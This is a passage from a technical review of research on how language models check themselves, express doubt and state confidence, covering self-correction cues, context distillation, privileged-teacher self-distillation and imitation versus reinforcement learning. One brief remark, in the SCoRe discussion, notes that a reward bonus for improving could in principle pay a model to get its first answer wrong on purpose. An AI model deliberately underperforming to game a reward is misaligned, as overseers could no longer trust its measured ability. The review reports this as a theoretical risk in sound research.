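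Inserting the doubt from outside gives clearer evidence of whether it causes the answer to change. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro gave their smallest model each mathematics problem a second time, adding a cue that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." Accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. In 320,000 pairs of attempts, 50,574 wrong answers became right and 23,500 right answers became wrong.

Those counts make the gain less encouraging. The model's first attempts produced about 217,000 wrong answers and 103,000 right ones, and the second attempt corrected 23% of the wrong answers but spoiled 23% of the right ones. Accuracy improved because there were about twice as many wrong answers to fix. At the same rates, a model that was right 80% of the time would drop to about 66%, though a stronger model may well have better rates. The comparison also lacks a second attempt without the cue, which would have changed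 many answers by chance.

When every trace contains an error, a cue can only help. Chang, Lee and Wu (2025), in *Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models*, gave two small models school mathematics problems with flawed solutions, followed by a single word or symbol:

| What followed the flawed solution | Qwen2.5 3B, accuracy | Gemma 3 4B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A demand to answer ("Answer", "Result", "Output") | 5.1% | 14.7% |
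| A neutral symbol, such as "#" | 29.5% | 33.5% |
| A cue to reflect ("Wait", "Alternatively", "Check") | 39.7% | 58.6% |

Most of Qwen's improvement came from having room to continue, since a neutral symbol was enough. More than half of Gemma's improvement came from the cue. The flawed solutions came from outside the model, which matters because models tend to correct errors from other sources more readily than their own.

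### Interventions inside the model

An experimenter can also change a model's activations instead of its text. Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, compared Qwen models with versions distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They used a crosscoder, which breaks the activations of two models into a shared set of features, and found features for self-reflection and for verifying calculations that were largely specific to the distilled models.

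They then switched off features that were active at "Wait" and stronger in the distilled model. The distilled model's score for writing "Wait" fell sharply, while the base model's hardly changed. Some of this contrast follows from the method, because removing features chosen for their strength in one model will affect the other less. The test also measured only the score for writing "Wait", not the effect on the model's answers, so it locates the habit but doesn't show that the habit is useful.

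Strengthening a single feature made the distilled model reason at extreme length about simple questions such as "What is 5-1?" and check its answer repeatedly. A model can therefore check more even when it has no greater need to.

Distillation may build on components that the base model already has. *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (2025) reports that disabling as few as three attention heads, which carry information from one part of the text to another, stopped a model trained on one narrow task from verifying its results. Similar components existed in its base model and in a DeepSeek-R1 model. The task let the model check its result against information in the context, and the paper does not establish where checks that rely on general knowledge take place.

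To test whether confidence affects abstention, researchers have changed a model's confidence and measured how often it abstains. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* gave Gemma 3 27B factual questions with four possible answers and a fifth option to abstain. Without steering, the model abstained on 28.2% of the questions. The researchers then built a steering vector from 50 questions the model had answered correctly, 25 with high confidence and 25 with low confidence. They used only correct answers so that the vector would reflect confidence and not accuracy. Steering towards low confidence raised abstention to 66.5%, and steering towards high confidence cut it to 7.0%.

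In a statistical breakdown, the shift in confidence accounted for 67% of the effect, and a change in how the model acted on a given level of confidence accounted for 26%. That division is partly circular because the researchers measured the shift as the change in the probability of the best answer minus the change in the probability of abstaining, and the latter is very close to the outcome they wanted to explain. They also used the gap between the two probabilities to choose the questions for the vector, so steering may have pushed the model directly towards or away from abstaining.

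Even so, the experiment shows that an internal state can control whether a model answers, though in Gemma that state tracked errors poorly. At the low-confidence extreme, Gemma answered only a third of the questions and got 59.2% of those right. At the high-confidence extreme, it answered 93% and got 53.7% of those right, so withholding most of its answers raised accuracy by only 5.5 percentage points. Activations just before the answer separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59.

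### When a check is worth its cost

Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Verification Dilemma* that reasoning models check themselves too much. They had GPT-5 label the reflective steps of four models on mathematics problems, separating changes of strategy from rechecks of an intermediate result. About 85–95% of the rechecks only confirmed the result the model already had. Kang and colleagues found a similar pattern in reflections after a first answer.

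A self-check that finds an error 5–15% of the time can be worth running. A smoke alarm goes off less often than that and is still worth having. The value of either depends on the share of problems it detects, the damage it prevents and the harm done by false alarms.

The break-even point is easy to work out. Let *r* be the share of checks that turn a wrong answer into a right one, *s* the share that do the opposite, *c* the cost of a check and *L* the loss from a wrong answer. The check is worth making if

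$$r - s > \frac{c}{L}$$

If a check takes 100 tokens and a wrong answer only means solving the problem again, which took Qwen3-8B about 11,000 tokens in Long and colleagues' tests, the check is worthwhile if it corrects a net one answer in 110. When 5% of the results it examines are wrong, it must correct about 18% of those errors, or about 37% if it also spoils 1% of the right results. If a mistake is a hundred times as bad, such as a wrong dose, a check that spoils nothing needs to correct fewer than one error in 500.

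Long and colleagues also measured what happens without the checks. Whenever a model began a recheck, they inserted a sentence telling it that the result needed no further checking. Responses became 11–13% shorter, and average accuracy over five benchmarks fell by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 2.1 for QwQ-32B and 2.3 for a 7-billion-parameter student of DeepSeek-R1. (The paper gives 1.4, 1.7 and 2.5, which don't match its own scores.)

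For Qwen3-8B, the suppressed rechecks had taken about 1,350 tokens per problem and produced 1.2 more right answers per 100 problems. Each extra right answer therefore took about 116,000 tokens, roughly ten times as many as solving a problem. For the DeepSeek student, each took about 37,000 tokens. The rechecks are worth running wherever a mistake does real harm, but not for casual questions.

A developer can also suppress only the checks that are likely to be unnecessary. Long and colleagues stored 10,000 past rechecks, noting whether each had corrected anything. They suppressed a new recheck only when more than 80% of the 30 most similar stored ones had been unnecessary. Average accuracy stayed within a point of the original, and responses were still 8–9% shorter.

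The case for self-checks that rarely change an answer assumes that they work when the answer is wrong, and some tests suggest that they often don't. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE*, inserted prompts telling Qwen3-8B that its earlier reasoning contained an error. While the model was still on its first solution, it made a real correction 67.1% of the time. When it had moved on to further solutions, 64.2% of its responses were "fake corrections", which changed the wording but kept reasoning from the same error, and in 31.1% it refused to correct anything.

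The same study found that on a 2025 mathematics competition, later solutions changed correct first answers to wrong ones about two to four times as often as they corrected wrong ones. By contrast, Kang and colleagues found that stopping Qwen3-8B at its first answer lowered its accuracy. The two studies used different problems and divided traces differently, and neither explains the disagreement.

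Outside mathematics, telling a model which of its answers failed may not be enough for it to correct them. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, asked eight models to write trick questions whose obvious answer is wrong, without copying any from published tests. Three of the eight also judged the results, and each model then explained its failures and tried again. The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%, but it could not have fallen, because the models retried only the questions that had failed. About 85% of the unsuccessful retries repeated the same kind of fault. Reasoning models improved no more than the others.

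### Checks learned from examples and from reward

Most of these experiments can't separate the effects of the two kinds of training. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro trained their models only with RL, and Baek and Tegmark examined only distilled ones. The models that Zhao, Sun and colleagues tested differ in size and family as well as in training, and the abstention experiment used an ordinary instruction-tuned model.

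Blocking words that express doubt allows a closer comparison. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, prevented models from writing "wait", "hmm", "check", "but" and about a dozen similar words. They classed the three models below as trained with RL. The accuracy figures are averages over three mathematics competitions.

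| Model | Accuracy, unrestricted | Accuracy, words blocked | Reduction in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 77.1% | 78.3% | 16–31% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 73.1% | 76.0% | 23–28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.8% | 81.5% | 13–16% |

Distilled Qwen3 models, by contrast, lost accuracy under the same restriction, and lost more on harder problems. Accuracy also fell when Hu, Lu and colleagues blocked similar words in their model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. A version of the same base model trained with RL alone rarely used those words.

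One explanation is that students learn to start a check with particular words and have trouble starting one without them, whereas reward-trained models can start one in other ways. In an example that Wang and colleagues examined, Qwen3-32B still checked its work with the words blocked and rejected an invalid solution to an equation. But the distilled Qwen3 models were also smaller than Qwen3-32B, and Phi-4-reasoning-plus had been trained to imitate another model's traces before its RL.

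The contrast also disappears when researchers suppress the checks instead of the words expressing doubt. In Long and colleagues' experiment, QwQ-32B, which Wang and colleagues class as reward-trained, lost almost as much accuracy as the model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Qwen3-8B, which learned largely by distillation from larger Qwen models, lost the least. Distilled models may therefore depend more than reward-trained models on the wording of doubt, but benefit equally from the checks that follow it.

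## Training a model to act as if the prompt were still there

Examples in a prompt stop working once the prompt is gone. Context distillation trains the model to behave as if the prompt were still there, which makes it the most direct way to turn an in-context demonstration into trained behavior. The method goes back to *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) and *Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022).

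### How context distillation works

Suppose a developer has a prompt *c* that shows a model how to flag doubtful claims. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin et al., 2026) describes the ordinary method, in which the same model is both teacher and student. The teacher receives *c* followed by a question *x* and writes a response *y*, so nobody has to write responses or supply the right answers. The student receives only *x*, and training adjusts its weights until it gives *y* about the same probabilities as the teacher did. The developer repeats this with many questions, because a single one might teach the student that response and little else.

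The objective is to minimise the difference between the two copies' predictions:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_{\text{teacher}}(y \mid x, c)\ \|\ p_{\theta}(y \mid x)\bigr)$$

Here θ is the student's weights, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, defined as KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P* log(*P*/*Q*). It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and its value depends on which one comes first. The formula above uses the forward KL, which puts the teacher first and mainly penalises the student for giving low probability to text the teacher often produces. The reverse KL puts the student first and mainly penalises it for producing text the teacher almost never would.

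The choice can decide whether doubt survives. Suppose that after a shaky step the teacher is torn between "Wait" and "So", and that neither of two students can match it exactly:

| | "Wait" | "So" | An irrelevant word | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 50% | 49% | 1% | | |
| One-sided student | 1% | 98% | 1% | 1.62 | 0.64 |
| Spread-out student | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.36 | 0.91 |

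The forward KL favours the spread-out student, which still writes "Wait" but also a lot of nonsense, while the reverse KL favours the student that has almost stopped expressing doubt. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of self-distillation, cites a comparison on translation, summarisation and arithmetic in which the reverse KL gave the best performance and the least varied output.

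### Medical and safety prompts

*On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combined this method with on-policy distillation. The student wrote the responses without the prompt, and training reduced the reverse KL divergence between its predictions and the prompted teacher's.

They tested this with one prompt optimised for medical exam questions and another for recognising harmful content. Each model's teacher was a frozen copy of itself. The table shows accuracy on 500 held-out questions for each task.

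| Model and task | No prompt | With the prompt | Ordinary distillation | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, medical | 68.4% | 72.2% | 75.2% | 76.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical | 59.4% | 66.4% | 71.0% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, medical | 46.4% | 52.6% | 58.5% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, safety | 70.7% | 75.3% | 77.2% | 79.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, safety | 30.7% | 69.5% | 83.3% | 83.1% |
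| Qwen2.5 7B, safety | 69.1% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 78.1% |

Every distilled model did better than the original model did when given the prompt. They must therefore have gained something besides the prompt, and Ye and colleagues point out that training exposed them to more questions from the same source.

On-policy distillation did less harm than the ordinary method to performance outside the trained task. When a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model learned the safety prompt from a larger Qwen, on-policy distillation roughly preserved its accuracy on medical questions, while the ordinary method left it about 4 points lower. In another test, Qwen3-1.7B learned from a prompt of lessons about a simple navigation game. Its score for following general instructions fell from 67.3% to 65.1% with the ordinary method and to 67.1% with the on-policy one.

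None of these experiments used a prompt about expressing doubt. They show that training can reproduce a prompt's effect on answering medical questions and classifying harmful content, which are narrow tasks with a right answer for each item. How much doubt a model should express depends on its own chance of error. If a prompt makes a model hedge without regard to its errors, as many prompts in earlier experiments did, distilling it would only train the model to keep hedging at the wrong times without the prompt.

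### When the prompt comes back

If a model has absorbed a prompt, supplying the prompt again should make no difference. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Returns*, tested this with on-policy context distillation in 14 combinations of model and task. In eight of them, restoring the prompt lowered accuracy and turned many right answers into wrong ones.

The clearest case is Llama 3.2 3B on medical questions. Before training, the prompt raised its accuracy from 60.0% to 73.2%. After training, its accuracy was 74.8% without the prompt, and adding the prompt lowered it to 65.3%. With the prompt, the trained model got 15.7% of the questions it had answered correctly without it wrong.

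Some other figures overstate the prompt's harm. In a navigation game, one model lost 41.2% of the games with the prompt that it had won without it. The model chose its moves partly at random and played each game only once under each condition, so some of those wins would have become losses anyway. In the medical and safety tests, which involved no such randomness, the share of spoiled answers ranged from 3.7% to 15.7%. Each combination had only one training run.

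This happens because the objective trains the student's behaviour without the prompt but does not constrain its behaviour with the prompt. Wang, Chen and colleagues added a second term to the objective that pulls the model's output with the prompt towards its output without it. For Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy with the prompt rose to 75.3% and the share of spoiled answers fell to 1.6%. In one game where the trained model still benefited from the prompt, the added term reduced its win rate with the prompt from 86.5% to 70.1%.

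Their results also qualify two earlier findings. They measured the untrained Llama 3.2 3B at 60.8% on the safety task, whereas Ye and colleagues measured it at 30.7% with the same data source. Part of the large gain in the first table therefore probably depends on how the researchers prompted the model for answers and read them. They also found that training Llama 3.1 8B on the medical prompt substantially lowered its accuracy on the safety task, so on-policy training doesn't always protect other abilities.

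When a developer trains a model to doubt itself, one practical risk is that a customer will then add a prompt asking for the same caution. Nobody has tested whether the combination would make the model hedge twice as much, hedge less, or hedge at worse moments.

### A teacher that has seen the answer

The prompts described so far were the same for every question. In on-policy self-distillation, the teacher's prompt instead includes information about the particular question, such as a worked solution. The method appeals to developers because it doesn't require a larger model.

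Robert and Qader borrow a rule from robotics to say when this is safe. Giving the teacher extra information does harm when the student has no way to reconstruct it. In one experiment they describe, a simulated driver that saw the exact layout of the road taught another that had only a camera. This worked because the second driver could recover the layout from the image. A student can easily learn a general instruction because it is the same every time, but cannot reconstruct the answer to an unseen question.

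Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, extend the argument about copying a better-informed demonstrator to stated confidence. Let μ(*x*) be the student's chance of getting question *x* right, and μ_T(*x*, *z*) the teacher's chance when it also sees the hint *z*. If the hint is informative, the teacher's chance depends on *z*, which the student can't see, so no rule based on the question alone can reproduce it.

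Suppose a student model gets 40% of a certain kind of question right. Its teacher sees the solutions, gets 98% right and states 98% confidence, which is perfectly calibrated. A student that copies this confidence will also state 98%, but it can't see the solutions and will still get 60 of every 100 questions wrong. Its Brier score will be about 0.58, worse than the 0.24 it would get by stating 40%.

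The student errs toward overconfidence because developers pick hints that help, usually correct solutions, and these raise the teacher's confidence on nearly every question. If the teacher instead saw only whether the student's answer had been marked right or wrong, and stated 100% or 0% accordingly, those figures would average 40%, the student's actual accuracy. The student would then have no reason to be overconfident overall.

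Zhang, Peng and colleagues are less convincing when they argue that, because the teacher is less uncertain about what to write, the student's own predictions must become artificially sharp. That doesn't always follow. A student that can't tell which answer its teacher has seen does best by staying split between them, like Gao's student with the two dates for the bridge. A stated confidence is different because the teacher would write the same high figure whatever the answer.

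### What happened to stated confidence

To test the argument, Zhang, Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Olmo 3 7B on chemistry questions and on tasks that require choosing a software tool. In one version of the training, the teacher saw an expert's response. The table gives accuracy and average stated confidence before training, after this ordinary self-distillation, and after their modified version.

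| Model and task | Accuracy before | Confidence before | Accuracy, ordinary | Confidence, ordinary | Accuracy, modified | Confidence, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, chemistry | 31.0% | 89.7% | 49.1% | 97.2% | 50.0% | 38.2% |
| Qwen, tools | 64.7% | 97.1% | 67.6% | 99.6% | 70.6% | 69.9% |
| Olmo, chemistry | 33.8% | 83.1% | 45.2% | 88.2% | 44.8% | 52.9% |
| Olmo, tools | 54.4% | 91.1% | 67.6% | 98.1% | 72.1% | 89.1% |

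Confidence rose in every row, as the argument implies. The gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed in all four rows, from 58.7 points to 48.1 for Qwen on chemistry, because accuracy rose more than confidence did. These figures contradict the paper's own claim that self-distillation widened the gap. It is fairer to conclude that self-distillation left the models severely overconfident and pushed their confidence closer to the maximum.

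When a model's stated confidence is close to 100%, it can stop distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured how often a right answer got strictly higher confidence than a wrong one, counting ties as failures. For Qwen on the tool tasks, this fell from 0.396 to 0.085, because almost all comparisons are ties when a model nearly always states 100%. But for Olmo on the same tasks, it rose from 0.351 to 0.503.

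Copying could also explain some of the confidence more simply. In the tool tasks, the expert responses shown to the teacher ended with the line "Confidence: 1.0". The teacher could have copied that line, and the student could have copied the teacher, without either drawing on the solution.

The remedy works under both explanations. Like fine-tuning on confidence labels, it uses the student's own success rate, which can be estimated well enough from eight graded attempts per question. This rate replaces the confidence figure in both the student's text and the teacher's prompt. Distillation then proceeds as before, so the teacher still guides the reasoning.

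This training lowered confidence sharply while accuracy held steady or improved. Qwen became underconfident by 12 points on chemistry, while Olmo remained overconfident on the tool tasks. Qwen's average confidence on the tool tasks (69.9%) nearly matched its accuracy (70.6%), but its expected calibration error (ECE) was still 0.228 because overconfidence on some answers offset underconfidence on others in the average. However, the share of pairs it ranked strictly correctly rose to 0.555, so it had learned to do more than lower its confidence on every answer.

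Some of the effect carried over to a new subject. After training on tools alone, Qwen's ECE on chemistry was 0.599 with ordinary self-distillation and 0.358 with the modified version. Much of that difference could arise because the modified version lowered confidence generally, since Qwen starts out heavily overconfident in chemistry.

### What happened to doubt in the reasoning

An informed teacher also affects how much doubt a model expresses. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026), by the group that installed doubt with 800 traces, examines how training can remove it. The group gave a 7-billion-parameter student of DeepSeek-R1 different amounts of help on 100 mathematics problems that it usually failed, and counted how often it used ten words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check".

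| What the model saw besides the problem | Right answers | Tokens per response | Doubt words per response | Doubt words per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| The final write-up of a solution | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| Its own earlier response, written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| A full solution, including the reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

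When the model could see the full solution, it almost stopped doubting. Shorter responses explain most of the fall in the count, but the rate per 1,000 tokens also fell by two-thirds. Surprisingly, the write-up in the second row barely reduced the doubt, even though it contains the answer. Robert and Qader rank the bare answer as the riskiest kind of hint. They admit that this ranking has only partial support, and the second-row result counts against it.

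Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned one copy of the same model on 800 correct responses it had written without help, and another copy on 800 correct responses it had written when given the full solution.

| Training | AIME24 | AIME25 | AMC23 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 37.9% | 89.1% | 92.2% |
| Unaided responses | 51.0% | 40.0% | 87.7% | 90.9% |
| Responses written with the solution | 20.2% | 12.7% | 57.0% | 65.5% |

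Both sets contained only right answers, yet training on the second cut the model's AIME24 score by more than half. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of doubt, since the unaided responses were about six times as long. The aided responses may also skip steps that the model can't fill in without the solution. In either case, the text that lowered the score came from a writer who had information the student would lack.

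On-policy training can do similar damage. The informed teacher has access to the solution, so it tends to give "Wait" a lower probability than the student does. Over thousands of steps, training the student to match the teacher can remove a habit that the student needs when it doesn't have the solution.

The same model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored about 40% lower on AIME24 and 15% lower on AMC23 when its teacher was given full solutions, and the losses were smaller when the teacher was given only the write-up. Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode also got worse on both tests. Letting the teacher's weights follow the student's, even slowly, made the results worse, probably because each more confident student then became the next teacher. Ye and colleagues also got better results with a frozen teacher.

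To test whether losing doubt was one cause of the fall in accuracy, Kim and colleagues used RL to reward the model for right answers but penalised the ten words expressing doubt, even in successful attempts. Responses became shorter and accuracy fell, though by less than under self-distillation. This is the best evidence that suppressing doubt causes some of the harm, but it doesn't show how much, because the penalty also discouraged the checks that those words usually introduce.

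### Why unfamiliar problems suffer most

Self-distillation has also produced gains. In chemistry, it made responses both shorter and more accurate. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference between the chemistry and mathematics results to the variety of the problems. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions but only six main types, and the test questions come from the same types. Their mathematics set has about 14,000 varied problems, and they tested the models on separate competitions.

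They tested this by training Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, on between 1 and 512 of the mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, self-distillation raised the training score quickly and made responses up to eight times shorter. At 512, the shortening began to hurt even the training score. On the unfamiliar problems of AIME24 and MATH500, self-distillation hurt performance most when the training set was smallest, whereas RL's results improved steadily as the set grew. A model has little need to question its approach to a type of problem it has practised, but doing so may be its only way to recover on a new type.

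This training does less harm to models that don't reason at length. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) measured how often a response reached a point where the reasoning could branch. The more information the teacher had, the less often reasoning models reached such points, while instruction-tuned models hardly changed. According to Robert and Qader, the study found accuracy losses of up to 17% in reasoning models and gains in instruction-tuned ones.

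A later experiment by Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), reported in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, complicates the explanation. They wrote six kinds of hint for each of 5,319 mathematics problems, from the bare answer to a full reasoning trace. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on its own short, direct answers and tested it with reasoning switched on. Accuracy rose by 2.4 points when the teacher saw full traces, 3.1 when it saw polished solutions, and 1.8 when it saw nothing extra. The 1.8-point gain probably arose because the teacher was in reasoning mode and the student wasn't.

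When the student instead trained on its own long reasoning, the same hints lowered its accuracy. SmolLM3-3B, a model from another family, showed the same reversal with full traces. The teacher made words of doubt less likely in both situations, so this effect alone can't explain why the hints helped in only one.

The researchers also removed the training signal at those words. The student's use of them changed by about 1% at most, and its accuracy did not improve. They ran this test only with short answers, where training was already helping, so the result doesn't rule out that suppressing doubt does harm. It is still unknown whether removing the signal would rescue a model trained on long reasoning.

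Their averages don't show when the teacher favours doubt. A teacher that has seen the solution can detect when the student has just made a mistake, and might then give "Wait" a higher probability than the student does. Its feedback could in principle teach the student to doubt at the right moments, even if it discourages doubt overall. Robert and Qader report one result that points this way. The student scored 5.27 points higher when the teacher saw a critique that kept the student's correct steps and rewrote only the wrong ones than when the teacher saw a reference solution.

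### Choosing a teacher for doubt

The safest source of examples to imitate is a teacher that has no more information about the question than the student will have. The simplest such teacher is the student itself, responding either unaided or with a general prompt about when to express doubt. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, training on unaided responses did no clear damage but also brought no clear improvement.

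A developer can still use the answer key to grade finished attempts and set the confidence figures, as Zhang, Peng and colleagues did, as long as the teacher doesn't have access to the key while it reasons. Cacioli's failed experiment showed that the questions the student gets wrong have to stay in the data.

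## Imitation compared with reward on the same model

Training a model on its own attempts avoids the problem of a better-informed teacher, but it doesn't guarantee that the model learns to correct itself. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) showed this with Gemini models that are now several generations old. The model solved a problem, read an instruction saying the solution might contain an error, and wrote a second solution. The instruction was the same whether the first solution was right or wrong, so the model had to judge whether to change anything.

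### Learning to correct a first attempt

Kumar and colleagues built two sets of training examples from Gemini 1.5 Flash's own solutions to MATH problems. For a method called STaR, they kept only the cases in which the model had corrected a wrong solution. For Pair-SFT, they paired a wrong solution with a separate right solution to the same problem. They compared models fine-tuned on these examples with one trained by their own RL method, SCoRe. The last two columns give shares of all 500 test problems.

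| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong turned right | Right turned wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR, plus examples of keeping a right answer | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT, plus examples of keeping a right answer | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
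| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Imitation failed in two ways. First, the fine-tuned models often made tiny edits or none at all, and one version of Pair-SFT never turned a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse. Second, the models learned to correct the original model's errors rather than their own. As Pair-SFT training went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of first attempts by the original Gemini, but worse at correcting its own new first attempts.

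RL removes this mismatch because the model always practises on its current attempts. Yet ordinary RL also produced a model that rarely changed its answer. On the training problems, a model can earn full reward without learning to correct itself, by getting the first answer right and repeating it. SCoRe therefore begins by rewarding only the second attempt, while a penalty keeps the first attempt close to the original model's. It then rewards both attempts and adds a bonus of α(*r*₂ − *r*₁), where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one.

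If α is 2, a wrong answer followed by a right one receives a total reward of 3, two right answers receive 2, and a right answer followed by a wrong one receives −1. In principle, this rewards a model for getting its first attempt wrong on purpose. But Gemini's first-attempt accuracy on MATH rose, so there is no sign that it learned to do this.

SCoRe's second attempts were 10.2 percentage points more accurate than Pair-SFT's, but 7.6 of those points came from better first attempts. Self-correction added 4.4 points with SCoRe and 1.8 with Pair-SFT, a difference of 13 problems in 500. Compared with the original model, SCoRe improved mainly by keeping right answers. The share of problems where it changed a right answer to a wrong one was 14.4 points lower, while the share where it corrected a wrong answer was only 1.2 points higher.

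The advantage of RL was larger in programming. On HumanEval, a set of coding tasks, accuracy rose from 52.4% to 64.6% between attempts with SCoRe but fell from 56.1% to 54.3% with Pair-SFT. Imitation had taught Gemini to repair another model's errors but not its own. On faulty programs written by PaLM 2, accuracy was 59.8% with Pair-SFT, almost the same as with SCoRe (60.6%) and higher than without training (47.3%).

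### Whose error the model is correcting

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, seems to contradict this, because a small amount of imitation greatly improved self-correction there. Tsui placed the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own response, and let the model continue. In one example, a model corrected a user who had written that 1 + 1 is 3, but ended its response without comment when the same claim appeared as its own. Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot:

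$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy when the error is the model's}}{\text{accuracy when the error is the user's}}$$

If a model reaches the right answer 60% of the time after a user's error and 21% of the time after its own, the blind spot is 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training.

Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data, since the median example in several ordinary instruction sets contains no words such as "Wait" or "However", while the median examples in two large collections of reasoning traces contain 30 and 170. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 short reasoning traces reduced its blind spot by 76%. The model improved on arithmetic and mathematics problems even though more than 98% of the traces came from outside mathematics, so it had learned a fairly general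 habit. After training, it recovered from 61.9% of the simplest errors placed in its responses, but only 23.2% of errors taken from real solutions to harder problems.

The two studies measured different things. The blind spot measure compares a model with its own performance on a user's errors, so it shows how far the model uses an ability it already has. Every test contains an error, so a model isn't penalized for questioning everything. In the experiments by Kumar and colleagues, the errors were the model's own and about half the first answers were right, so needless changes lowered accuracy.

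In a further test, Tsui collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, then presented them to the models as a user's. The models caught only 4.3–10.8%. The original Gemini likewise fixed about 10% of its wrong first answers (4.6 out of 47.4). A cue or a few thousand traces can stop a model from carrying on past an error it can recognise, but it fails to recognise most of its own errors even in someone else's text.

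Researchers can also use imitation first and then reward, as in the priming experiments on Countdown. In *S²R*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) built examples from a model's own wrong solutions. Each wrong solution was followed by a check that found the mistake, and each example ended with a correct solution. During fine-tuning they trained the model only on the checks and the final solutions, so it didn't learn to write the errors. They then used RL with a reward for a correct final answer.

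Llama 3.1 8B's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks was 36.6% at the start, 36.7% after imitation and then 40.3% after RL. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average rose from 35.6% to 59.3% after imitation and then to 62.4% after RL. Much of Qwen's gain from imitation may reflect learning to answer questions at all, since it began as a base model and its developer's instruction-tuned version scores 59.9%. RL also made Qwen's checks more accurate, increased the share of wrong answers it fixed and reduced the share of correct answers it changed to wrong ones.

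A plain reward for correctness could improve the checks here because the model tried again when it judged its solution wrong and stopped when it judged it right. A bad check therefore often made it miss the reward.

### Confidence before, during and after reasoning

Li, Du and colleagues (2026) compared the training methods more directly in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mixture of mathematics problems. One copy imitated correct traces from a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, another learned by on-policy distillation from the same 32-billion-parameter model, and the third learned by RL with a reward for correct answers.

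They measured confidence as the average of −log *p* over the *k* most probable next tokens, which is higher when the probability is concentrated on fewer tokens. Two tokens at 50% each give 0.69, while one at 99% and one at 1% give 2.31, because the unlikely token contributes a large value. The table shows how well the model's confidence before any reasoning predicted whether it would solve a problem. It also shows accuracy when the answer was chosen by a vote among the model's sampled solutions, and when only the most confident 10% of solutions were counted.

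| Training | AUROC before reasoning | All solutions vote | Most confident 10% vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| SFT | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| RL | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

Before reasoning, on-policy distillation gave the most useful confidence, and SFT made it slightly worse than in the original model. The RL model's AUROC was 0.320, well below the 0.5 expected by chance, because it tended to be more confident on problems it would fail. Reversing its confidence would give an AUROC of 0.680, the best of the four. Li, Du and colleagues conclude that the RL model was poor at assessing difficulty, but its confidence could still be used to predict failure. A developer would need graded problems to discover that the confidence was reversed.

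The researchers stopped solutions partway through reasoning if confidence fell too low. Cutting the token budget to 30% this way raised accuracy on AIME24 from 18.8% to 26.9% for the SFT model, from 20.8% to 26.5% for the on-policy model and from 21.6% to 22.9% for the RL model.

After reasoning, only the RL model gained from selecting confident solutions, and more than half of that gain came from AIME25, which has only 30 problems. The other two trained models did worse with selection, but that alone doesn't show that their confidence was misleading, because voting over a random tenth of the solutions would also be less reliable than voting over all of them. The on-policy model has a clearer problem, because late in its reasoning on AIME24 it became more confident in wrong solutions than in right ones.

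These results don't measure doubt expressed in words, because a model that gives "Wait" or "I'm not sure" a probability of 99% counts as highly confident here. The comparison also covers only mathematics and a single 7-billion-parameter model. Within those limits, no training method produced the best confidence at every stage, and imitating a teacher's correct traces did not make the student better at predicting its own success.

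### Imitating the model's own grades

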